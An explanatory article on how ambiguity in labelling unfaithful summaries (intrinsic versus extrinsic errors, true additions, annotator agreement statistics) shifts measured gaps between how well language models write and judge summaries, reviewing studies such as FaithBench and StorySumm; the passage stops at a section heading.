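# Ambiguity in what counts as an unfaithful summary, and its effect on measured gaps between writing and judging

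## What is an unfaithful summary, and which gap is being measured?

A summary is unfaithful when it contains something that its source, the document it summarizes, does not support. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes write summaries that add details the source lacks or get its details wrong. Researchers usually call these errors hallucinations. Some researchers count how often a model writes unfaithful summaries, while others give a model a source and a summary and test whether it can tell if the summary is faithful. A model or method that checks summaries in this way is called a detector, or judge. A model's generation–judging gap is the difference between how well it judges summaries and how well it writes them.

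Both measurements require someone to decide which summaries are faithful, and careful readers sometimes disagree about whether a statement is a fair inference from the source or an invention. The rule used to settle these cases therefore affects the error counts, the detector scores and the gap between them.

### Faithful to the source, true of the world

A claim in a summary is faithful if the source supports it, and factual if it is true of the world, whether or not the source mentions it. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) treat faithfulness as entailment, so a summary is faithful only if it must be true whenever the source is true. They note that support from general knowledge is enough for factuality.

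An invented example shows the difference. Suppose this news item is accurate: "The Forth Bridge in Scotland reopened to trains on Monday. Engineers had closed it for nine days to replace a cracked steel plate." A summary of it might contain any of these four sentences.

| Summary sentence | Faithful? | Factual? |
|---|---|---|
| Trains are crossing the Forth Bridge again after a nine-day closure. | Yes | Yes |
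| Engineers kept the bridge shut for nine weeks. | No, the source contradicts it | No |
| The bridge first opened in 1950. | No, the source gives no opening date | No |
| The bridge first opened in 1890. | No, the source gives no opening date | Yes |

A reader who has only the news item can't tell which of the two sentences about the opening date is correct. That takes outside knowledge, and a reader who has it may appreciate the correct date.

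A passage can also support a false summary or contradict a true one. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a set of summaries by ten LLMs with human labels, gives the hypothetical example of a passage which states that water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is then factual but unfaithful. By the same reasoning, a summary that repeats the passage's mistake is faithful even though it is false.

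Papers use these words loosely. *TRUE* (2022), which brings 11 existing datasets into one format, uses "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" interchangeably, although it tests only whether the source supports the text. In the titles of summarisation papers, "factual consistency" often means faithfulness to the source rather than truth.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

The most widely used division of unfaithful content comes from Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They count a summary as hallucinated if it has any run of words the source does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the source count as supported. They divide the unsupported material by where it came from.

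An intrinsic error misrepresents material from the source. In one example, the source is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The article names Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Khan, London and the office of mayor all appear in the article, but nothing in it indicates that Khan had been mayor.

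An extrinsic error adds material that the source does not contain. Another system's summary of the same article gave Goldsmith the first name Nigel, which is not in the text. A third system correctly placed the election in 2016, but this is also extrinsic because the article does not give the year. Maynez and colleagues call such correct additions factual hallucinations. In the bridge example, the nine-week closure is an intrinsic error and both opening dates are extrinsic.

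Intrinsic errors need not contradict the source outright. Maynez and colleagues also class "former London mayoral candidate", said of Goldsmith, as intrinsic because the article does not confirm it. Bao and colleagues instead define an intrinsic error as one that the passage contradicts, and an extrinsic error as one that is both unsupported and untrue. The correct opening date of the bridge is extrinsic under the 2020 definition, but the 2024 definition puts it in a separate class of "benign" hallucinations, so two papers can report different numbers of extrinsic errors for the same summaries. The broader definition, which counts as extrinsic whatever the source neither states nor contradicts, is easier to apply because a labeller doesn't first have to find out what is true.

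### How researchers build a detection benchmark

To test how well a detector works, researchers need a set of summaries already labeled as faithful or unfaithful. Building that set takes four steps.

1. Collect sources and summaries of them, usually by several models.
2. Have people read each summary against its source and label it.
3. Reduce those labels to one answer for each summary, the gold label.
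4. Run detectors on the same summaries and count how often they give the gold label.

For FaithBench, Bao and colleagues took passages and summaries from a public leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells AI search and summarising tools. They favoured summaries on which popular hallucination detectors disagreed, to avoid wasting people's time on errors that software already catches. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked each suspect run of words, labelled it and wrote down a reason. Two or three annotators read each summary independently and then discussed it. The benchmark has 660 summaries of 66 passages. Bao and colleagues warn that results on it may not hold for summaries in general, because the selection favours hard cases.

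The third step can be a simple majority vote. Maynez and colleagues collected three judgements on each of 2,500 pairs of article and summary, and *TRUE* gives each pair the label that at least two of the three annotators chose. Other benchmarks require unanimity. The label is called "gold" because detectors are scored against it, but it can be wrong. A detector that disagrees with it is marked wrong even when the annotators made the mistake.

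### Balanced accuracy and macro F1

A detector's accuracy, the share of summaries on which it matches the gold label, is misleading when consistent summaries are much more common than inconsistent ones, or the reverse. The mix varies widely between datasets. In the collection that *TRUE* assembles, 81.6% of the summaries in SummEval count as consistent with their sources, compared with 10.2% in the data from Maynez and colleagues.

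In a hypothetical set of 100 summaries, the gold labels mark 90 as faithful and 10 as unfaithful. Detector A passes every summary regardless of its content. Detector B passes 81 of the 90 faithful summaries and flags 7 of the 10 unfaithful ones.

| | Raw accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A (passes everything) | 90% | 50% | 47.4% |
| Detector B | 88% | 80% | 73.5% |

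Detector A, the useless one, has the higher raw accuracy. Balanced accuracy corrects this by averaging the share of faithful summaries that a detector passes and the share of unfaithful summaries that it flags. Detector B scores 90% on the first and 70% on the second, for an average of 80%. Detector A scores 100% and 0%, for an average of 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

Macro F1 also gives both classes equal weight, but it treats false alarms differently. For each class, it combines precision (the share of summaries given the label that deserved it) with recall (the share of summaries deserving the label that received it). The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Detector B flags 16 summaries and is right about 7, so its precision on unfaithful summaries is 43.8%, its recall is 70% and its F1 is 53.8%. Its F1 on faithful summaries is 93.1%. Macro F1 is the plain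 average of the two, 73.5%.

Unlike balanced accuracy, macro F1 depends on the share of summaries that are unfaithful. If Detector B has the same error rates for faithful and unfaithful summaries on a benchmark where half the summaries are unfaithful, its balanced accuracy stays at 80% while its macro F1 rises to 79.8%. A difference in macro F1 between two benchmarks may therefore reflect only a difference in that share.

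### Cohen's kappa

The same problem arises when researchers check how well two annotators agree. If nearly all summaries are faithful, two people who almost always answer "faithful" will usually agree, even if neither reads carefully. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two annotators label 100 summaries as follows.

| | Second annotator: faithful | Second annotator: unfaithful | Total |
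|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: faithful | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| First annotator: unfaithful | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 83 + 3 = 86 summaries, which sounds good. But each of them says "faithful" 90% of the time. If they handed out their labels at random in those proportions, they would both say "faithful" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of summaries and both say "unfaithful" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

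κ = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The value is low here because, as the table shows, at least one annotator flagged 17 summaries but both flagged only 3 of them. Had each annotator called half the summaries unfaithful, the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72. When one label is much more common than the other, a low kappa therefore doesn't prove that the annotators were careless, and it is best read alongside the raw figures. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha, which Bao and colleagues use, also handles missing labels.

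### The generation–judging gap

The simplest version of the gap compares the share of a model's own summaries that are faithful with the model's accuracy at detecting unfaithful summaries, usually its balanced accuracy. If the accuracy is higher, the model appears to judge better than it writes.

The two numbers are on different scales, however, because a judge that guesses still gets 50% balanced accuracy, while a careless writer has no guaranteed minimum score. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) avoids the mismatch by scoring both abilities through the quality of summaries. A model writes two summaries, a discriminator (a judge trained to predict whether an answer has flaws) picks the better one, and people rate the pick. The gap is how much better the picked summaries are than the model's average summary. *Can Large Reasoning Models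 Self-Train?* (2025) uses a similar definition for problems with a known answer, where the gap is positive if the answer a verifier selects from several candidates is right more often than a single attempt. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), the generator and the verifier may be different models, and the gap is called the self-improvement gap when one model does both.

Even a plain accuracy score for the judge involves a choice of weights. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, study facts that models recall from memory. They compare "What is the capital of France?" with "Is Paris the capital of France?", and score the judging side as

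(1 − α) × (chance of accepting a correct answer) + α × (chance of rejecting a wrong one)

where α is the share of candidate answers that are wrong. Setting α to one half gives balanced accuracy. They then subtract whatever a judge would earn by always giving the commoner verdict. Applied to Detector B, with faithful summaries in the place of correct answers, this yields 80 − 50 = 30 points above trivial guessing when α is one half. At α = 0.1, the actual mix in the example, it yields 88 − 90 = −2. The detector has not changed, and its apparent worth has gone from considerable to nil.

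The measured gap also depends on which wrong answers are used. Davidson and colleagues point out that a judge will reject "Banana" as the capital of France far more easily than "London", and a detector will likewise look better when tested only on crude errors than on subtle ones. They also criticise researchers for treating "the" gap across recall, reasoning, code and aesthetic judgement as a single thing. Summarising differs from these tasks because the model has the source both when it writes and when it judges. A figure for the gap therefore means little unless it is reported with how writing and judging were each measured.

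People care about the gap because they want to use models to check models. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) says that several common techniques assume judging is easier than writing. If judging is easy and reliable, a developer can have a model produce many outputs and use a judge to discard the bad ones, rank the rest or supply the reward in training. Saunders and colleagues also want to use models for scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise models on tasks too hard for people to check unaided. They are optimistic because they think recognising an error is generally easier than avoiding it, much as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving one, though they accept that this will not hold for some tasks.

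For language models, judging may even be harder than writing. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) hypothesizes that these models acquire the ability to generate more readily than the ability to understand, whereas people usually find generating harder. In one of its examples, GPT-4 wrote a story in which friends spend years sketching designs for a house, then asserted that the story contained only one design. The model had misjudged what its own text supported. The direction of the gap should therefore be measured for each task.

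Measuring that gap for faithfulness depends on human labels, both to score models as writers and to score them as judges. Bao and colleagues use one set of labels to rank ten LLMs as writers and to score detectors. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, had two graduate students label 2,044 summary sentences and used the labels to assess GPT-5 in both roles. Automatic leaderboards also depend on human labels. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, describe how Vectara's leaderboard uses a detector to rate more than 130 LLMs, but Vectara trained that detector partly on RAGTruth, a dataset that people had labelled. Saunders and colleagues also took human ratings as the truth, and they list as a limitation that they had no objective way to check them. If an annotator changes the label on a model's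 summary, that can change both the model's score as a writer and the answer a detector must give to be marked correct.

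## How often do annotators agree, and are agreed labels right?

Published agreement between annotators on faithfulness ranges from about 0.2 to above 0.8, measured by kappa or alpha. Much of that range comes from differences in who did the labelling, what they labelled and which statistic the researchers chose. High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are correct, because several annotators can miss the same error.

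### Published agreement figures

In an early study, *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) paid untrained online crowd workers to decide whether each sentence of a news summary was correct given the article. To find out how many workers they needed, they collected 14 labels for each of 140 sentences from 50 summaries. They merged these labels with a statistical model that accounts for differences in workers' reliability, then compared the result with a gold standard made by two annotators from their own laboratory. Cohen's kappa between the merged labels and the gold standard levelled off at 0.74 with nine workers.

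In this experiment, Falke and colleagues measured how many workers it takes for a combined verdict to match that of two specialists, not how often individual workers agree with each other. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) instead describes the result as agreement between annotators, which it says reached 0.75 only with 12 annotations per example.

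Kryściński and colleagues tried crowdsourcing the labels but found the agreement and general quality too low to rely on, so they labelled 931 development examples and 503 test examples themselves. A detector's score on the test examples therefore measures how well it matches the judgement of a team that was building its own detector, FactCC.

Crowd workers also made mistakes on a simpler task. Falke and colleagues assembled 373 source sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence, and people preferred the incorrect one 16.1% of the time.

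Later studies measured agreement between annotators. *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (Koh, Ju and colleagues, 2022) had three annotators check 4,190 sentences from summaries of scientific papers and government reports. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (Liu, Deb and colleagues, 2022) used workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk (MTurk), who had passed a qualification test, for its dataset of news summaries, DeFacto. *TOFUEVAL* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) used professional linguists to check summaries of broadcast interviews and city council meetings. *FACTPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave plain-language summaries of clinical trials to two fifth-year medical students.

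| Source | Annotators per item | What they judged | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | Three | Sentences | Fleiss' kappa | 0.52 |
| Tang and colleagues | Two linguists | Sentences about interviews | Cohen's kappa | 0.42 |
| Tang and colleagues | Two linguists | Sentences about council meetings | Cohen's kappa | 0.34 |
| Liu and colleagues | Three crowd workers | Whole summaries, any error | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.53 |
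| Liu and colleagues | Three crowd workers | Whole summaries, extrinsic error | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.56 |
| Liu and colleagues | Three crowd workers | Whole summaries, intrinsic error | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.19 |
| Joseph and colleagues | Two medical students | Accuracy of a trial's reported findings | Randolph's kappa | 0.47 |
| Joseph and colleagues | Two medical students | Whether a sentence adds information | Randolph's kappa | 0.65 |
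| Joseph and colleagues | Two medical students | Whether an added passage is correct | Randolph's kappa | 0.86 |

The medical students' figures look better partly because they use Randolph's kappa. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it assumes that people who guess would use every label equally often, so with two labels chance agreement is always 50%. The two annotators in the earlier worked example, whose Cohen's kappa was 0.22, would have a Randolph's kappa of (0.86 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.72. The students rated the trial findings on a four-point scale, so their Randolph's kappa of 0.47 means that they gave the same rating about 60% of the time.

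The students agreed more on whether an added explanation was correct than on whether it was an addition. For example, one LLM replaced "third molars" with "wisdom teeth". Someone with medical knowledge can confirm that the terms mean the same thing, but a reader could call the change either a translation or an addition. The 0.86 agreement on correctness also covers only the 48 passages that both students had marked as additions, so it excludes the disputed ones.

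The linguists had to explain every sentence they flagged, so Tang and colleagues could see why they disagreed. Most disagreements arose because one annotator had flagged a sentence for something that does not make it unfaithful, such as an omission or a failure to address the requested topic. Tang and colleagues then read the explanations and removed the mistaken flags, without knowing which model had written each summary. The kappas of 0.42 and 0.34 describe the labels before this review. The review could not find errors that the linguists had missed, because a sentence that nobody flagged had no explanation to read. Koupaee and colleagues later labelled the meeting summaries again for ambiguity.

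The figures in the table all date from 2024 or earlier, and some newer labelling procedures do not produce a comparable number. In the baseline stage of *Faithful by Design* (2026), which covers LLM summaries of clinical trials, a single annotator scored 51 output pairs. Ding and colleagues had a second annotator review the labels in their 2025 dataset. A reviewer who can see the first label isn't giving an independent opinion, so agreement between the two would mean less than the agreement reported in the table.

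### Added and misread material

The crowd workers who labelled DeFacto agreed more on extrinsic errors, where the summary adds content the source lacks (alpha = 0.56), than on intrinsic errors, where it garbles the source (alpha = 0.19). One might expect the opposite, since added content can be correct, such as an accurate date.

Rarity explains part of the difference, since a rare label lowers alpha just as it lowers kappa. In the full dataset, workers reported extrinsic errors in 58.8% of summaries and intrinsic errors in 22.0%. If the 100 summaries on which Liu and colleagues measured agreement had the same mix of errors, we can convert the alphas into plain rates of disagreement. Two workers who each reported intrinsic errors in a random 22% of summaries would disagree on 2 × 0.22 × 0.78 = 34.3% of them. An alpha of 0.19 means the workers disagreed 19% less often than that, or on 27.8%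 of summaries.

| | Extrinsic error | Intrinsic error | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of summaries | 58.8% | 22.0% | 71.1% |
| Alpha | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Estimated disagreement between two workers | 21.6% | 27.8% | 19.5% |
| Estimated chance that a second worker confirms a report | 82% | 37% | 86% |

Simple disagreement rates differ by only about six percentage points. But when one worker reported an intrinsic error, a second worker would have confirmed it only 37% of the time.

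Some of these disputes are about the type of error. Two workers disagreed about intrinsic errors on 27.8% of summaries, but about whether there was any error on only 19.5%. So on at least 8.3% of summaries, both workers considered the summary unfaithful but only one reported an intrinsic error.

Intrinsic errors are probably also harder to notice. In one example from DeFacto, a summary named the television programme *Planet Earth II*, which the article never mentions. A worker can catch that by searching the article for the name. An intrinsic error reuses words from the article, so the worker has to notice that the summary has combined them wrongly. The evidence covers only 100 summaries by one model, but it is enough to show that annotators disagree about more than additions.

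### Judging clauses instead of whole summaries

Long summaries are harder to check carefully. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more. Only 44 had people evaluate the summaries, and 37 of those asked them to judge the whole summary at once. Twelve reported how well their annotators agreed.

Krishna and colleagues compared two ways of labelling the same 120 summaries, which covered science fiction stories and biomedical papers. In one, annotators rated each summary as a whole. In the other, three annotators judged each clause as faithful or unfaithful, and the summary's score was the share of clauses judged faithful. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the biomedical papers. It fell less, from 11.7 to 9.3, for biomedical summaries by models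 prevented from copying long phrases.

Averaging alone would produce some of this improvement. Suppose an annotator marked each clause faithful with 80% probability, at random. A single verdict, scored 0 or 100, would have a standard deviation of 40 points, but the average over 20 clauses would have a standard deviation of only 40 / √20 = 8.9 points. Annotators can therefore give a summary similar scores while disagreeing about which clauses are wrong. This disagreement matters a great deal for a detection benchmark, where each clause or sentence may need its own gold label, but it matters little for ranking summarizers, and both methods ranked the systems in the same order. For the stories, the whole-summary ratings also came from an earlier study with its own annotators, so the annotators differed as well as the unit they rated.

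### Oversight and ambiguity

Two annotators may disagree because one overlooked an error, or because both noticed the same thing and judged it differently. In the earlier bridge example, a hurried annotator might pass the summary with "nine weeks" in it, but would change the label once someone pointed to "nine days" in the article. More time, more readers or better training will reduce oversights like this. The linguists who flagged omissions made a similar mistake, since checking the written definition settled the matter.

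Ding and colleagues give an example of real ambiguity. According to a news article, the golfer Jack Nicklaus set an age record in 1963 as the youngest wearer of a green jacket, and he received a sixth jacket in 1986. An LLM summarized this as six wins at the Masters Tournament, whose winner receives a green jacket. A golf fan will find that claim in the article, but someone who doesn't follow golf will not. Pointing to the passage won't settle the disagreement, because both have already read it and they lack a rule about how much outside knowledge a reader may use. On average, about 9% of the sentences that models wrote for this dataset needed outside knowledge in this way.

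Grammar can have the same effect. Another summary in the dataset describes a factory that "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source dates the protests to 2007 but not the relocation. The sentence is faithful if "in 2007" modifies the protests and unfaithful if it modifies the relocation.

Annotators may also agree on the facts but differ about how much a flaw matters. One summary in the medical dataset named the two drugs a trial compared but didn't mention that patients received each with a third drug. The medical student who rated it noticed the omission, wrote that it "doesn't seem very important" and rated the description as accurate. A stricter annotator could have noticed the same omission and given a lower rating.

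Adding annotators helps catch oversights, because each new reader may notice something the others missed, but it does not resolve ambiguity. If 60% of careful readers would accept the Masters claim, a hundred annotators will split roughly 60 to 40, and a majority vote will hide the split.

To catch mistakes in their labels, Ding and colleagues had five LLMs judge the sentences they had not already classed as ambiguous or dependent on outside knowledge. They then rechecked any sentence where at least one LLM disagreed with the human label. They warn that this kind of check can't distinguish a wrong label from an ambiguous sentence, so a person has to look at each disagreement.

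### StorySumm

In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) tested how many errors a careful labelling process still misses. They collected 32 short stories, typically less than a page long, from two Reddit forums and had LLMs including GPT-4 and Claude 3 write three summaries of each, 96 in all. Stories are a hard test because a late twist can change the meaning of an earlier line. In one story, the narrator asks a woman to be his valentine and reports that "her heart was mine", then kills her and cuts out her heart. One summary described him as a protagonist who dreams of finding love.

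To choose their annotators, the researchers first had four workers from MTurk and four from Upwork, a freelancing site, label every summary. A summary passed if at least three of the four workers in a group called it faithful. The MTurk workers passed 97% of the summaries and the Upwork workers 64%. The researchers did the same task themselves and passed 45%. These figures alone do not show who was right, since a reader who flagged every summary would pass 0%. To find out, someone has to check the flagged passages.

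For the main labelling, Subbiah and colleagues hired three Upwork workers who had passed a trial exercise. The workers labelled each sentence and justified every flag, and a summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them flagged the same sentence. Fleiss' kappa was 0.85, which researchers would normally take as a sign of excellent labels. By these labels, 63.5% of the summaries were faithful.

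Subbiah and colleagues then relabelled the summaries in two other ways. Three of the researchers, acting as experts, judged each summary as a whole and discussed disagreements until they all agreed. In a hybrid protocol, GPT-4 listed possible inconsistencies and three new Upwork workers decided which were real.

The researchers merged the three sets of labels. They kept every flag from the Upwork workers and the experts, but reviewed the hybrid flags and removed those they considered wrong. The merged labels mark 60 of the 96 summaries as unfaithful, so the faithful share fell from 63.5% to 37.5%. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

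| Protocol | Summaries flagged | Flags kept after merging | Share of the 60 unfaithful summaries found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork workers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 35 | 58% |
| Experts, whole summaries | 43 | 43 | 72% |
| Hybrid, with GPT-4's suggestions | 65 | 50 | 83% |

Only 20 of the 60 were caught by all three protocols. Only the Upwork workers caught 2, only the experts caught 4, and only the hybrid protocol caught 6. In one of those 6, a woman approaches a man, who turns her down. His husband then insults her, but the summary says the same man did both.

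The Upwork workers could agree so well and still miss so much because annotators who all overlook an error still agree with each other. If each of three annotators independently has a 10% chance of noticing a subtle error, all three will pass the sentence 73% of the time, and at least two will flag it only 2.8% of the time. If each has a 95% chance of noticing an obvious error, at least two will flag it 99% of the time. A set of summaries with many faithful sentences, some obvious errors and some subtle ones can therefore have a high kappa even though two or more annotators rarely flag the same subtle error.

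Subbiah and colleagues present the missed errors as oversights that are obvious once pointed out, and many are. But their experts initially agreed unanimously on only 46% of the labels, compared with the 25% expected from three people tossing coins. Subbiah and colleagues read this as proof that even experts struggle to catch every error. It could equally mean that the experts sometimes saw the same thing and judged it differently, and discussion produces a single answer in either case.

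At least one of the merged errors looks ambiguous. In one story, a small terrier hears someone say "I'll see you tomorrow" with such feeling that he concludes his name is Tomorrow. The summary calls him "a small terrier named Tomorrow". The experts flagged this because a reader can infer that Tomorrow isn't his name, but another careful reader might accept it, since the story follows the dog's point of view.

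An error also isn't necessarily real just because people accept it when they see it. In another story, the narrator, Hope, lives under a curse placed on her father. GPT-4 suggested that the summary was wrong to call Hope a victim of the curse, and the workers agreed. The researchers rejected the flag because Hope also suffers under the curse and describes herself as cursed. Workers flagged 65 summaries after reading GPT-4's suggestions, and the researchers rejected the flags on 15 of them.

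StorySumm also excludes any story its researchers found too ambiguous to agree on. It is therefore good evidence that careful annotators overlook errors, but it can't show how common ambiguity is.

### How the merged labels changed the scores

Subbiah and colleagues scored the experts and several automatic detectors on both sets of labels. The best detector was FABLES, in which ChatGPT splits a summary into claims and GPT-4 checks each one. FABLES dates from 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to current detectors. The comparison is still useful because only the gold labels changed, while the experts' and FABLES's answers stayed the same.

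| | Unfaithful summaries flagged | Faithful summaries passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, first labels | 24 of 35 | 42 of 61 | 68.7% |
| FABLES, first labels | 24 of 35 | 40 of 61 | 67.1% |
| Experts, merged labels | 43 of 60 | 36 of 36 | 85.8% |
| FABLES, merged labels | 35 of 60 | 26 of 36 | 65.3% |

FABLES appears about as good as human experts on the first labels, but trails them by more than 20 points on the merged labels.

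The first comparison was unfair to the experts. They had flagged 19 summaries that the Upwork workers passed, and the comparison counted all 19 as false alarms, even those with real errors that the workers had missed.

The second comparison was unfair in the opposite direction. The researchers added all of the experts' flags to the gold labels, so the experts could not raise a false alarm and were guaranteed to score 36 out of 36 on the faithful summaries. If they had flagged 43 summaries at random, all 43 would have counted as unfaithful and they would still have scored 100% on the rest. FABLES could still raise false alarms, and of the 21 summaries that it flagged but the Upwork workers passed, the merged labels confirmed 11 as unfaithful and left 10 as false alarms.

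Four summaries are in the unfaithful group only because the experts flagged them. As a rough correction, if those four count as faithful, the experts catch 39 of 56 unfaithful summaries and pass 36 of 40 faithful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 79.8%. FABLES would score between 60.2% and 68.8%, depending on how many of the four it flagged, which puts the experts 11 to 20 points ahead. They were probably better than FABLES, though by less than on the merged labels. Even this correction isn't fully independent, because the same research team decided which hybrid flags to keep. A cleaner test would score the experts on labels from people outside the team.

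Relabelling lowered some detectors' scores and raised others. GPT-4 with a simple yes-or-no prompt fell from 63.0% to 57.8%, while two older detectors, UniEval and AlignScore, rose by about 9 and 5 points on the test set, though both stayed below 55%. The new labels also worsened the models' measured performance as writers, raising the share of their summaries counted as unfaithful from 36.5% to 62.5%.

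### Missed errors in other benchmarks

StorySumm is small, and its stories are unusually tricky. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, looked for missed errors in four benchmarks that give each summary a single label. They suspected that annotators who give only one label judge the summary by their overall impression. Under the usual strict rule, a three-sentence summary with one unfaithful sentence is unfaithful, but an annotator may label it faithful because most of it is right.

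To test this, they had five LLMs judge every sentence separately, then combined the verdicts by taking either the minimum or the mean. The minimum follows the strict rule, so a single unfaithful sentence gives the summary a 0. The mean gives partial credit, so a summary with one unfaithful sentence out of three gets 0.67. If annotators apply the strict rule and the LLMs are accurate enough, the benchmark's labels should correlate more closely with the minimum. The labels correlated more closely with the mean for all five LLMs on two benchmarks, AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on the other two.

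Zhang and colleagues also checked some summaries that the benchmark labels as faithful but in which all five LLMs had flagged a sentence. One of the researchers compared the flagged sentences with the source by hand.

| Benchmark | Share of "faithful" summaries with a sentence that all five LLMs flagged | Flagged sentences that the reviewer found unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
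| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The samples are small, and the reviewer labeled only the flagged sentences, so they could tell which ones the LLMs had objected to. The two benchmarks with the strongest results provide the weakest evidence about human annotators. AggreFact-Other includes claims and answers to questions as well as summaries, and in a separate random sample the reviewer found 54% of its sentences too fragmentary or unclear to label. For HaluEval, Ding and colleagues list the annotator as ChatGPT, and some of the errors are stray website text in the summaries.

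AggreFact-CNN, a benchmark of news summaries, is a better test of human annotators, and the check found few missed errors there. The 2% figure is probably an underestimate, because the LLMs miss errors too. The reviewer found a mix of faithful and unfaithful sentences in 28% of 25 random summaries from that benchmark, while the LLMs on average found such a mix in 14% of the whole benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues' results also don't show why annotators pass a flawed summary. They may miss the bad sentence, or notice it and think it too minor to fail the whole summary. More careful reading would help only in the first case.

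## Is true information that the source does not contain an error?

Careful annotators can disagree about a statement that is true but missing from the source. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives an example from a BBC article about the European migrant crisis. The article refers to "Mr Juncker", and a model's summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". His job and first name are correct, but neither appears in the article.

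A summary that adds true information missing from the source is a grey case, meaning that careful, competent annotators can defend labelling it either faithful or unfaithful. A labelling convention is the rule for settling such cases. A strict convention counts them as unfaithful, and a lenient one counts them as faithful.

### The strict position

People often read a summary to find out what a document contains. Suppose a lawyer asks for a summary of a witness statement that mentions a red car. The summary adds the car's registration number, which is in police records but which the witness never gave. Although the number is correct, the lawyer will now wrongly believe that the witness remembered it.

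Additions are also harder to check, because the source alone can't confirm them. Cao and colleagues tested a simple check that searches the article for each name, place, date or number in the summary. Its macro F1 was 91.7% at identifying details that the article doesn't support, but 74.2% at identifying untrue details.

Some additions are true now but were not true when the source was written. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, had GPT-4o write background descriptions of people and places mentioned in news summaries. It described Donald Trump as the 45th US president, serving from 2017 to 2021. If a summary of an article from early 2016 included that description, readers would think the journalist already knew who would win that year's election.

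The user may also have ruled out additions. Ding and colleagues, for example, prompted their summarizers to "stick to the answers provided solely by the text in the passage provided". A model that adds a fact from memory has disobeyed that instruction, even if the fact is correct.

### The lenient position

In 2020, Maynez and colleagues wrote that researchers had not agreed on whether to tolerate true information that a summary adds to its source. They favoured tolerating it when it makes the summary better. People naturally draw on what they know when they summarize, and a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game. A summary for a particular audience may also have to explain things that the original readers already knew. If a summary adds Juncker's title, for example, a reader who has never heard of him learns why his speech matters. Cao and colleagues argue that such additions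 can help readers, so researchers shouldn't treat them like false ones.

Journalists make such additions too. Maynez and colleagues (2020) had annotators check 500 summaries that BBC journalists had written for their own articles. In 76.9% of them, all three annotators marked at least one word as unsupported. Under the strict convention, only 23.1% of the journalists' summaries count as faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best of the four models in the same study.

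However, the comparison is unfair to the journalists. In this dataset, the "summary" is the article's introductory sentence and the "source" is the rest of the article. The journalists expected people to read both, so they did not need to repeat the opening facts later. The result is a good reason not to use the strict convention on this dataset, but it is weaker evidence that people want additions when they ask for a summary of a complete document.

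### How often additions are true

Even someone who cares only about truth might prefer the strict convention if most additions are false. Maynez and colleagues had annotators check the models' unfaithful summaries against Wikipedia and Google and concluded that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. Counting the true ones as acceptable raised the best model's score only from 26.9% to 34.7%.

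Cao and colleagues found a much higher share of true additions. They extracted 2,838 entities (names, places, dates and numbers) from 800 BBC article summaries generated by BART, then a leading summarization model. Two of the researchers and three graduate students labelled the entities.

| Label | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Added and true | 441 | 15.5% |
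| Added and not confirmed as true | 421 | 14.8% |
| Taken from the article but misused | 55 | 1.9% |

Of the 862 added entities, 441 were true, or 51%.

The two studies used different models and counted differently. Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries, and counted one as factual only if all three annotators agreed that everything in it was true. For example, the summary that correctly dated the London election to 2016 also named a Conservative MP, Zac Goldwin, who doesn't exist. The whole summary therefore counts as false, whereas a count of entities would still include the date as correct. If each addition independently had a 51% chance of being true, a summary with two additions would be entirely true only 26% of the time, and one with three only 13%.

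### A separate label for world knowledge

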